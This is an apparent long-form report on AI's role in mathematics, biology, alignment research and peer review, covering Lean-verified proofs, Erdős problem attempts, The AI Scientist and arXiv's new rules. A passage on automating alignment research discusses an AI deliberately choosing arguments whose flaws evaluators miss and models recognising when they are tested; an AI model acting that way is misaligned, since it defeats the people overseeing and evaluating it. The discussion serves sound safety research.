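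A high failure rate is tolerable when results take little effort to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that address 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,000. The project would have been impractical if specialists had needed to read an attempt at each of those.

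### What a Lean check leaves open

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement in the code, but people care about the statement they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement could compile. A mistake that made a hard theorem trivial would be worse, because a proof of the trivial version would pass.

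This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement takes a couple of lines on top of a library that experts had checked. Other statements are much longer. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the theorem's exceptional cases.

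A Lean file can also prove less than its paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Lean itself had a soundness bug in 2026, which is one reason to run several independent checkers. Still, papers without Lean code are riskier. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code.

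Checking that a theorem is correct doesn't show whether it is worth having. The new 3-SAT algorithm has almost no practical use. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical solvers use. A likely reason is its running time. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about 0.71*n* for a million variables, worse than the roughly 0.39*n* that older algorithms guarantee, and 0.36*n* for 10<sup>100</sup> variables. The algorithm also doesn't help with other famous hard problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

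The proof's value is to theory. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. They may still be true, and researchers now have to find out which are. People could also learn from the proof quickly, since two computer scientists posted simpler versions within days.

Explaining the Riemann proof has taken longer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) also checked it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. But Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers is unfinished. Its 22 November draft reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but does not prove outright. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem now, but they will need longer to learn what else the proof's methods can do.

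### From 700 Erdős problems to a handful of new solutions

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and other mathematicians have to read them. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In a Google DeepMind study, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used AI to attempt 700 problems that the site listed as open. A model screened the answers, and human experts graded what was left:

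| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers the AI screening judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers the experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 or 5 |

Of the 200 graded answers that had passed the AI screening, the experts found 137 flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but did not meaningfully answer the problem. This can happen when a problem is loosely worded and the model solves a trivial reading of it instead of the question Erdős was asking.

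Feng and colleagues classed eight of the remaining 13 as solutions already in the literature and five as seemingly new, after moving one from the second group to the first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which appeared in November, counts four as new. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without attribution.

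There were four new solutions, one for every 50 answers the experts graded. If grading each answer took three hours, a figure invented for illustration, each new solution would require 150 hours of specialist work, not including the search for earlier solutions.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700, or about 2%, should not be read as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that the system only found in the literature, and the 700 problems were labelled open in a database but were not all known to be unsolved. The grading also gives little information about correct answers that the AI screening may have thrown away.

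A Lean check would have spared the experts most of the 137 flawed answers, provided the models could have formalized the correct ones. It would not have shown which answers were already known. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalized the proofs in Lean. One of these problems, number 397, turned out to have been set in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

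Formal statements do not remove the problem of interpretation either. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search in which an agent worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which depends on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Both results are correct, but someone still has to decide which version matters.

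Human referees can judge more than whether a proof is correct, but this takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research, thirty referees assessed the correctness, novelty, exposition and citations of 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees on each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these judgements are subjective and that the organizers would need to repeat the whole effort for every new system.

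The 700-problem study also describes the situation in early 2026. AI has since solved several Erdős problems that were famous in their fields, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had criticised using the website's problems to measure AI progress, partly because so many were obscure, but he and Adamczewski call these later solutions "a watershed moment". Specialists had worked on the famous problems for years, so they could tell whether the answers were worth having without further study.

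### Drug candidates that work in cells

In biology, someone has to grow cells to test an idea, and this takes just as long when the idea came from a model. Co-Scientist's three successful leukaemia drug candidates passed a fairly cheap first test on cancer cells in a dish. This test doesn't show whether the liver would break the drug down or whether the drug would damage healthy bone marrow. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish are useless as medicines, so passing the test is weak evidence that a patient would benefit.

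Vorinostat, the cancer drug that Co-Scientist suggested for liver fibrosis, passed a somewhat more realistic test in lab-grown liver tissue, which imitates part of an organ. But the experiment was short, and fibrosis develops over years. Side effects that are acceptable in a cancer drug may also not be acceptable in one taken long-term for a slower disease.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, went further towards closing the loop between ideas and experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate. A layer called the retinal pigment epithelium normally swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping this layer clear more debris, and suggested drugs that might do so.

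People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to try next. This led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. In the laboratory, the drug made retinal pigment cells take up more material. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug affected, and the results pointed to increased activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

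These experiments support the claim that ripasudil makes such cells engulf more material. They do not show that poor clearance causes patients to lose their sight, or that enough of the drug would reach the back of the eye. Ripasudil is given as glaucoma drops, which are meant to act at the front. Researchers would next need to work out the dose and how to deliver it, probably with animal studies. They would then need to run long trials in patients, because the disease progresses slowly. They could skip some of the early safety work because ripasudil is already in use.

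Historically, about nine in ten drugs that entered human trials never won approval. Even a clinical trial can leave doubt, as the small fish-oil trial did. A drug that works may still not be worth having if it is no better than what doctors already use.

### Work that no experiment settles

Philosophy, long-range strategy and parts of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) have no equivalent of the cell test. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) discusses this difficulty, comparing conceptual work with ordinary experimental science and with research in which a number measures success, such as the speed of a training method. In conceptual work, people mostly have to weigh the arguments themselves.

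Alignment research contains all of these. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce deception in small models, a set of tests gave a score within hours. It is partly a conceptual question whether a method that scores well would still work on a far more capable model, perhaps one that recognises when people are testing it. Nobody can run that experiment safely in advance, so researchers argue about which features of today's models will carry over to more capable ones.

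Carlsmith argues that conceptual work lacks the feedback that corrects evaluators' mistakes in other fields. Experts can disagree about an argument for decades, so their approval is a poor signal for training an AI or deciding when to trust one. The risk is greater if the AI is trying to mislead its evaluators, because it could choose arguments whose flaws they are unlikely to see.

Carlsmith still sees some hope, because automated researchers could start with experimental alignment work, which is easier to evaluate, and use it to improve the evaluation of other work. For example, they might measure how well an AI critic helps people find errors, or whether a model trained to reason honestly about checkable questions also reasons honestly about questions that are hard to check. People could also examine how a model reached its conclusion.

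Others take more confident positions on both sides of this debate. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, as when a referee takes hours to review a paper that took months to write. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the more likely failure is "slop", work that looks good to the people who asked for it but is wrong in ways they cannot detect, which he thought could happen without any intent to deceive.

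A case from philosophy gives each of them some support. Many philosophers had thought that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith therefore believes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers agree that he did not know it.

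A reader can follow that argument in minutes, which is consistent with Leike's view. Philosophers have proposed replacements for the old definition ever since but have not agreed on one. A single case that readers accept is enough to refute a general claim, but defending one requires showing that no such case exists. People can therefore use a machine that finds counterexamples well before they can trust one that offers theories.

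The error rate for theories is also very hard to measure. One could test judges on old arguments whose flaws were discovered later, but a language model has probably read about those flaws in training. One could also plant new flaws in good arguments and count how many the judges catch, but this wouldn't measure how well they catch the mistakes Wentworth worries about, which are the kinds nobody knows how to make yet.

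## The argument that AI can replace researchers as the source of ideas

Even where AI came up with an important idea, people did part of the work. Gary Peltz chose to ask about liver fibrosis, oncologists picked five leukaemia drugs from 30 candidates, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So the claim that AI can replace researchers as the source of ideas could mean that AI can do all of this work or only some of it.

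### Four degrees of replacement

AI might suggest ideas to a researcher, supply most of the ideas, choose among them, or decide which questions matter. To find out whether it can do each of these, we can take away what people contribute and see what is lost:

| Degree of replacement | What to take away | AI passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting ideas | People's hints about the answer | Some of its ideas are still useful |
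| Supplying most of the ideas | People's own ideas | The best idea left is about as good |
| Choosing among ideas | People's selection | The tested ideas succeed about as often |
| Deciding which questions matter | People's questions | The work is still worth having |

AI can already suggest useful ideas, as Co-Scientist did for liver fibrosis.

People who supply only a tenth of a laboratory's ideas can still matter a great deal if their ideas are different. Suppose a laboratory has 900 AI ideas and 100 human ones, with the same average quality and spread, and a perfect judge to find the best. If all 1,000 are distinct, discarding the human ideas lowers the expected quality of the best one by only 0.03 standard deviations. But if the AI ideas repeat one another as much as the Stanford agent's seemed to, the 900 amount to about 45 distinct ideas, and discarding the human ones lowers it by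 0.43 standard deviations.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical. The agents also mostly carry out work that people have assigned, so the answer is better evidence of their value for execution than for ideas.

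### The argument and its premises

The argument for complete replacement has five premises:

1. Experts rate AI ideas as highly as those of other experts.
2. AI ideas do as well as human ideas when someone tests them.
3. AI can pick out the good ones.
4. AI can pose the questions.
5. Research needs nothing else from people.

It is easier to support the weaker claim that AI can supply most of the ideas while people set the questions and choose among the ideas. That claim holds if AI ideas do as well as human ones in tests. Expert ratings matter only as evidence of how the tests would turn out, and the Stanford experiments suggest that the ratings are poor evidence.

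In those experiments, reviewers in 2024 scored the AI ideas above the human ones, which supports the premise about ratings. One objection is that the human participants submitted fairly ordinary ideas. A defender can reply that most research starts from ordinary ideas, so AI that matches them could replace researchers as the source of many ideas. This reply is weaker in fields where a few exceptional ideas account for most of the progress.

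The main objection to the premise about tests is the ideation-execution gap, meaning that the AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas once researchers carried them out. The defender can answer that those ideas came from a 2024 model and that nobody was allowed to revise them after seeing results. Later systems run experiments on their own ideas and change the plan as they go. Human reviewers have also evaluated work by one of these systems, The AI Scientist.

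### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford built The AI Scientist to do machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. Its first version, from 2024, started from a working program that people had written. A more independent version writes its own starting program and needs only a broad theme from people. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions.

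OpenAI's language model o3 first writes proposals that resemble paper abstracts, each with a problem, a new method and expected results. The model searches academic databases as it works, revises the proposals, and drops any that are too close to published work.

The system then experiments in four stages: it builds a basic working version, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter. Within each stage, it explores a tree of alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and code, and the software runs the code for up to an hour. If the code fails, the software marks that branch as faulty and records the error. If it works, another model checks the graphs for problems such as missing labels. The system then extends several branches at once, repairing some of the faulty ones and improving the most promising of the others. At the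 end of each stage, a model picks the best version as the starting point for the next.

One run tested whether slowing down part of a neural network's learning would stop the network from relying on shortcuts. The system built a set of digit images in which colour was a misleading clue. It then adjusted the strength of the slowdown, fixed a crash, and added two more sets of images to see whether the effect appeared there too.

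A model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from the system's notes and graphs. It searches for related work in 20 rounds and records a reason for each citation. An automated reviewer then scores the paper.

### Three submissions and one good score

The developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. Its reviewers assessed 43 papers and knew that some came from AI, but not which ones.

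One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not meet it. The developers withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as they had planned to do with any AI paper that passed, but the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. When the developers reviewed all three papers themselves, they judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

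The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, an average of 2.1 would get in, and one or none would get in about 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with papers of typical workshop quality or rather worse.

The score is also weak evidence that the system's ideas work when tested. The successful paper reported a negative result, and the workshop was about disappointing results, so reviewers could approve of the paper for an interesting failure even though its method did not work.

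People did not edit the papers, but they filtered the system's output at each stage. They chose the three submissions by checking that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. The developers point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. But reviewers would then have had to read the others too, and a smaller share would probably have passed. The filtering may have removed the kinds of mistakes that reviewers would notice first. The AI Scientist supplied the ideas, while people chose among its results and the workshop set the theme.

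The developers say the system can produce naive or underdeveloped ideas, implement the main idea incorrectly, make errors in experiments and lack rigour. It also duplicates figures and gives inaccurate citations. They add that it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas like the "great conceptual leaps" of science.

Most of these are failures of execution, which newer models have probably reduced. Sakana AI argues that once a new capability starts to work, it "becomes superhuman surprisingly soon". The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models, but higher scores from an AI judge for competent papers don't show that the system is getting closer to a conceptual leap.

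### Choosing experiments and choosing projects

The premise that AI can pick good ideas has gained support during 2026. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model or expert designed experiments one after another and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent implemented everyone's experiments, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill.

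The measure was how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it needed about 43% of the computing. The 95% interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is more efficient even at the low end. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

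Sherburn defines research taste to include picking interesting problems, but *TasteVal* does not measure this because each problem was fixed in advance. A researcher can also correct a bad choice of experiment within hours, whereas a laboratory that picks the wrong project may not find out for a year. So the result supports the premise for choices within a project, but is weaker evidence about choices between projects.

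OpenAI's account of its own research shows a similar division. In November 2026, the company estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The figures would overstate the improvement if researchers learned to assign tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they began assigning harder ones.

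A person first decided that each of these tasks was worth doing. Even with these gains, the November report described humans as "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also says that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even so, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

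The September report classified agents' text by type of work, and high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence that agents don't choose the research, because a decision takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out. A director who chose every project at a company would also write little of its text. The statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, but it describes how OpenAI has organized the work and doesn't show what would happen if agents set the priorities.

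Press reports can overstate the agents' contribution. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. OpenAI's figure was 3.1 agent-workdays of effort per human workday. OpenAI based it on how long the agents ran, so a day spent on a dead end counted as much as a day that led to a finding.

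### Solving a set problem and posing one

Someone can be excellent at solving problems but poor at finding them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested problem-solving with 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics. Without AI, a typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer.

One problem concerns a kind of extended black hole called a black string. A published paper contains a related calculation for five-dimensional spacetime, and the task is to find the answer in four dimensions. An agent has to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them, and take care at points where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong.

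GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right when the experts found errors in their own solutions. It solved 46 of the problems without internet access. The best agents now match world experts at calculations of this kind, and they cover far more specialties than any one physicist could.

But before Astra started, the specialists had picked a calculation related to current research, made sure that it had a definite answer, and found a method for reaching it. Just knowing that a problem is solvable is a useful hint. Astra missed three extra problems when offline, two of which it had wrongly rejected as impossible.

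Chandra and colleagues describe the earlier work of a physicist as building a theory, asking the right questions about it, and turning those questions into calculations. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents are not good at this, and when agents invent problems, they concentrate on details a person might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

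In other tests of physics research, people also choose the questions. *PHYRD* (2026) includes 43 "Discover" problems, which change the conditions of a published result and require a new analysis, but the benchmark specifies what to change. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also answered questions that people had asked, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers let 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic pose their own research questions. Each model proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics. With the sources hidden, doctoral students and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had advised Hall. They judged separately which study would answer its question more convincingly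 and which would teach more about something important.

GPT-4's study designs beat those in Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. The older models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that did not, which leaves open whether the states already differed in other ways. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or timing treats similar places differently. But the models mostly lost to Snyder's papers on the value of the question.

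The comparison favors the models in some ways and Snyder in another. Snyder's designs had to work with data that existed, while nobody carried out the models' proposals, so some of them may have been impractical. Some of Snyder's papers were also decades old, and methods have improved since. But highly cited papers by a leading expert are a much harder standard than the ideas an ordinary researcher might have on request, so a model could lose to them and still produce better questions than most political scientists.

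Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. They suggest that there may be no fixed standard for AI to meet, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But if the graders had shared no standard, the models' questions should have won about half the time. Perhaps the AI graders account for most of Snyder's lead, or the human graders share a preference too weak to show up as agreement on individual pairs.

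The premise that AI can pose the questions has less support so far than the other premises about AI's ability. A defender can fairly reply that nobody has shown that people do this reliably either. As Terence Tao reminded Patel, deep learning was a niche subject for a long time before it proved fruitful. If experts often fail to recognise an important question, AI may only need to fail less often. But training a model to do this is hard, because it can take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking.

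### Endless discovery, or breadth and depth

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at UBC who helped develop The AI Scientist, expects AI eventually to do much more than supply ideas. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, he describes communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries in "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery". In human science, most questions come from the answers to earlier ones. If AI agents could also find questions this way, people wouldn't need to give them each one.

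The AI Scientist's first version has a simple form of this open-ended process. It keeps an archive of ideas and proposes variations on them, so each round starts from the last. But an open-ended process must also keep finding directions worth following. A community of agents could produce more papers every day while drifting towards one popular theme, as most of Claude's ideas did when an automated system revised them. In mathematics, Lean would at least keep false results from becoming the basis for later ones. In other fields, agents that wrongly accepted one another's findings could spend a long time building on a mistake.

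Tao instead proposed dividing the work between AI and humans: "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth." AI would explore a whole field, make the easier observations and identify the "islands of difficulty" for human experts to study. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in the dark. They can reach the top of any low wall they find, but they can't hold on halfway up a high one and continue from there. When researchers systematically tried AI on Erdős problems, it solved perhaps 1% or 2% of them. Its results looked impressive because people mostly heard about the successes.

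Tao said this in March 2026, and the proofs of that autumn have weakened his claim about depth. Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm in a long run without human input, and that result is hard to call shallow. AI still has the advantage of breadth, since one system can try a thousand problems at once. But a division of labour that depends on AI being shallow may not last, and Tao also hoped that science would eventually get "both breadth and depth".

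### Whether choosing problems needs human purposes

Another objection to complete replacement would hold even if AI surpassed people at every research skill. Research is supposed to serve people's purposes, and which questions are important depends on what someone wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, take this view in a post quoted by The Decoder: "A key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing." They also write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Their view is therefore partly about what people should hand over, and people could still have good reason to keep a job after AI becomes able to do it.

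One reply is that AI could learn what people want. Funding agencies already choose projects on behalf of taxpayers who have never heard of them, and a model might predict the public's priorities better than a committee does. But people sometimes change their priorities after they see the results. They might want a treatment less once they learn its side effects, or care about a disease only after research shows how common it is. So even if a system predicts what people want, they still need to be able to say when it is wrong.

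This objection applies to less of a researcher's current work than it seems to. People with Raynaud's want their attacks to stop, but they don't need an opinion on whether to study platelets or artery walls. Once people have set a goal, an AI that is good enough at research could come up with nearly all the questions needed to reach it. People would still need to make decisions such as which diseases to relieve and how to divide spending, but that is closer to the work of a funder than of a scientist with an idea.

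Pure mathematics is a harder case because it often has no practical goal to work back from. Mathematicians value a theorem partly for the understanding it gives them, so without people there would be no obvious standard for which theorems matter. Tao suggested that persuasion may also stay a human part of science, because nobody knows how to score it well enough to train a model on it. His example was Darwin, who could not explain how inheritance worked but still convinced other scientists that the missing pieces would turn up, and they went looking for them. AI may well become persuasive anyway, but human researchers will take up its questions only if they find them worth their time.

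## Peer review when papers are cheap to produce

Scientists can read only a small share of new papers, and they rely on peer review to help them choose. Writing a paper used to take weeks or months, so few people wrote up work they expected referees to reject, and good writing was a sign of careful research. A language model can now write a polished paper in minutes. Referees still have an advantage over people who judge untested ideas, because they can examine results, but they now have far more papers to examine.

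### How the cost of writing filtered papers

Suppose a paper costs its author *c* to write, publication is worth *V* to the author, and the author expects to succeed with probability *p*. Submitting is worthwhile if

*p* > *c*/*V*

If writing a paper takes three months and a publication is worth a year's work (both figures are invented), writing is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If a model cuts the writing to a week, the threshold drops to about 2%. Authors will then submit papers they would once have abandoned, and these will be weaker on average even if every author is honest. Some will still be useful, such as sound experiments with negative results, which researchers often don't bother to write up.

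Referees could also treat good writing as evidence that a paper was sound. Suppose 80% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones are well written. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. If language models raise these shares to 98% and 95%, good writing multiplies the odds by only about 1.03, so referees learn almost nothing from it.

So making papers easier to write could harm peer review by sending referees more weak papers and removing a quick way to spot them. This argument assumes that authors who use models produce more papers, that good writing used to indicate good research, and that models have weakened that link.

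### The evidence from two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. These came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

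To detect AI-assisted writing, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with the original authors'. They then looked for the model's typical words in later abstracts. They counted each author as a language model user from that author's first flagged paper onwards, and compared these users' output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

Using a language model was associated with a 36.2% increase in papers on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The increase was between 43.0% and 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the time saved came from help with writing in English.

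The team then measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each preprint after peer review. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

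These results support the argument, but they don't establish cause and effect. An author who writes several papers in a short time is more likely to have one flagged, which could make it look as if the model increased their output. The detector also misses people who heavily edit a model's text, so the flagged papers may come from less careful authors. Referees may also have recognised the style and marked the papers down for it, so the reversal may partly reflect their dislike of AI prose.

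A reversed signal is still informative, because a referee who knew that a model had helped with a paper could count ornate prose against it, at least until models learned to write more plainly. The data end in June 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have much larger effects.

The old signal was also unfair because it partly measured fluency in English, so losing it helps researchers who do good work but find English difficult. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may judge them by the authors' reputations and institutions instead, which could hurt some of the same researchers.

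### How fast submissions are growing

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two.

The AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025 (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Its organizers recruited over 28,000 reviewers, nearly three times as many as the year before. Nearly 26,000 of the submissions became full papers (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026, *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*). At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

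AI research was already growing quickly, so these totals don't show how much of the increase is due to papers becoming easier to write. The effect is easier to see in papers that follow a template. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of suspected side effects, which anyone can search for reactions that people report unusually often with a particular drug. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) counts around 100 such studies in 2021 and 600 in 2024. In economics, one automated project produced more than 400 papers within two months, according to *Fighting Fire with Fire*.

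Another sign is the rise in references to papers that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. A count cited by The Next Web found at least one fake reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The count doesn't include papers whose authors caught and removed the fake references.

### How noisy review already was

An increase in weak papers would matter less if referees could reliably reject them. NeurIPS tested its reviewers in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 25.9% of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that another committee had the same paper.

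Of the 882 papers in the repeat, 99 were accepted by both committees and 203 by only one, so the committees disagreed on 23.0%. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than chance. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

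Some of this disagreement concerned borderline papers. It falls to 16.0% if a rejection and a narrow acceptance count as agreement when the committee thought the paper could go either way. But the committees agreed less on which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were chosen by both.

Noisy review rewards people who submit many papers. In 2021, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. If a rejected paper had an independent 14.9% chance at each of four more conferences, it would have a 48% chance of getting into at least one. The chance is lower for a hopeless paper, because the 14.9% includes near misses, but someone who can produce many papers with little effort doesn't need good odds on each one.

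Even if reviewers' error rates stay the same, an influx of weak submissions will lower the average quality of accepted papers. Suppose a conference accepts half of the strong papers and 15% of the weak ones. With 1,000 strong papers and 3,000 weak ones, it accepts 500 strong and 450 weak papers, so 53% of accepted papers are strong. If authors submit another 4,000 weak papers, that share drops to 32%. The conference could raise its standards, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary.

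Growth in submissions alone does not seem to have made reviewers less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate what a second committee would have decided. Estimated disagreement stayed between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The method probably understates disagreement, since it gave 21.9% for committees of four reviewers in 2021, while the NeurIPS experiment gave 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers. The data also end before the jump to 19,525 submissions at ICLR 2026.

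### Four new rules at arXiv

arXiv does not review papers in the way a journal does. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. Since autumn 2025, arXiv has introduced four rules to protect their time.

The first covers two kinds of computer science paper: review articles, which survey earlier research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the surveys it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. A language model can easily produce both kinds of paper because they can consist entirely of prose. But the rule passes the work to other referees, who are also overloaded, and delays useful surveys in fields that change within months. In a critical post, Avasthi (2026) argues that supporters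 of open science are accidentally rebuilding journals.

Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before then, an email address from a reputable institution was enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). The rule is meant to deter fraud and gives endorsers a reason to be careful about whom they support. But it is hardest on newcomers without contacts, and it does not limit established authors who start producing papers with AI.

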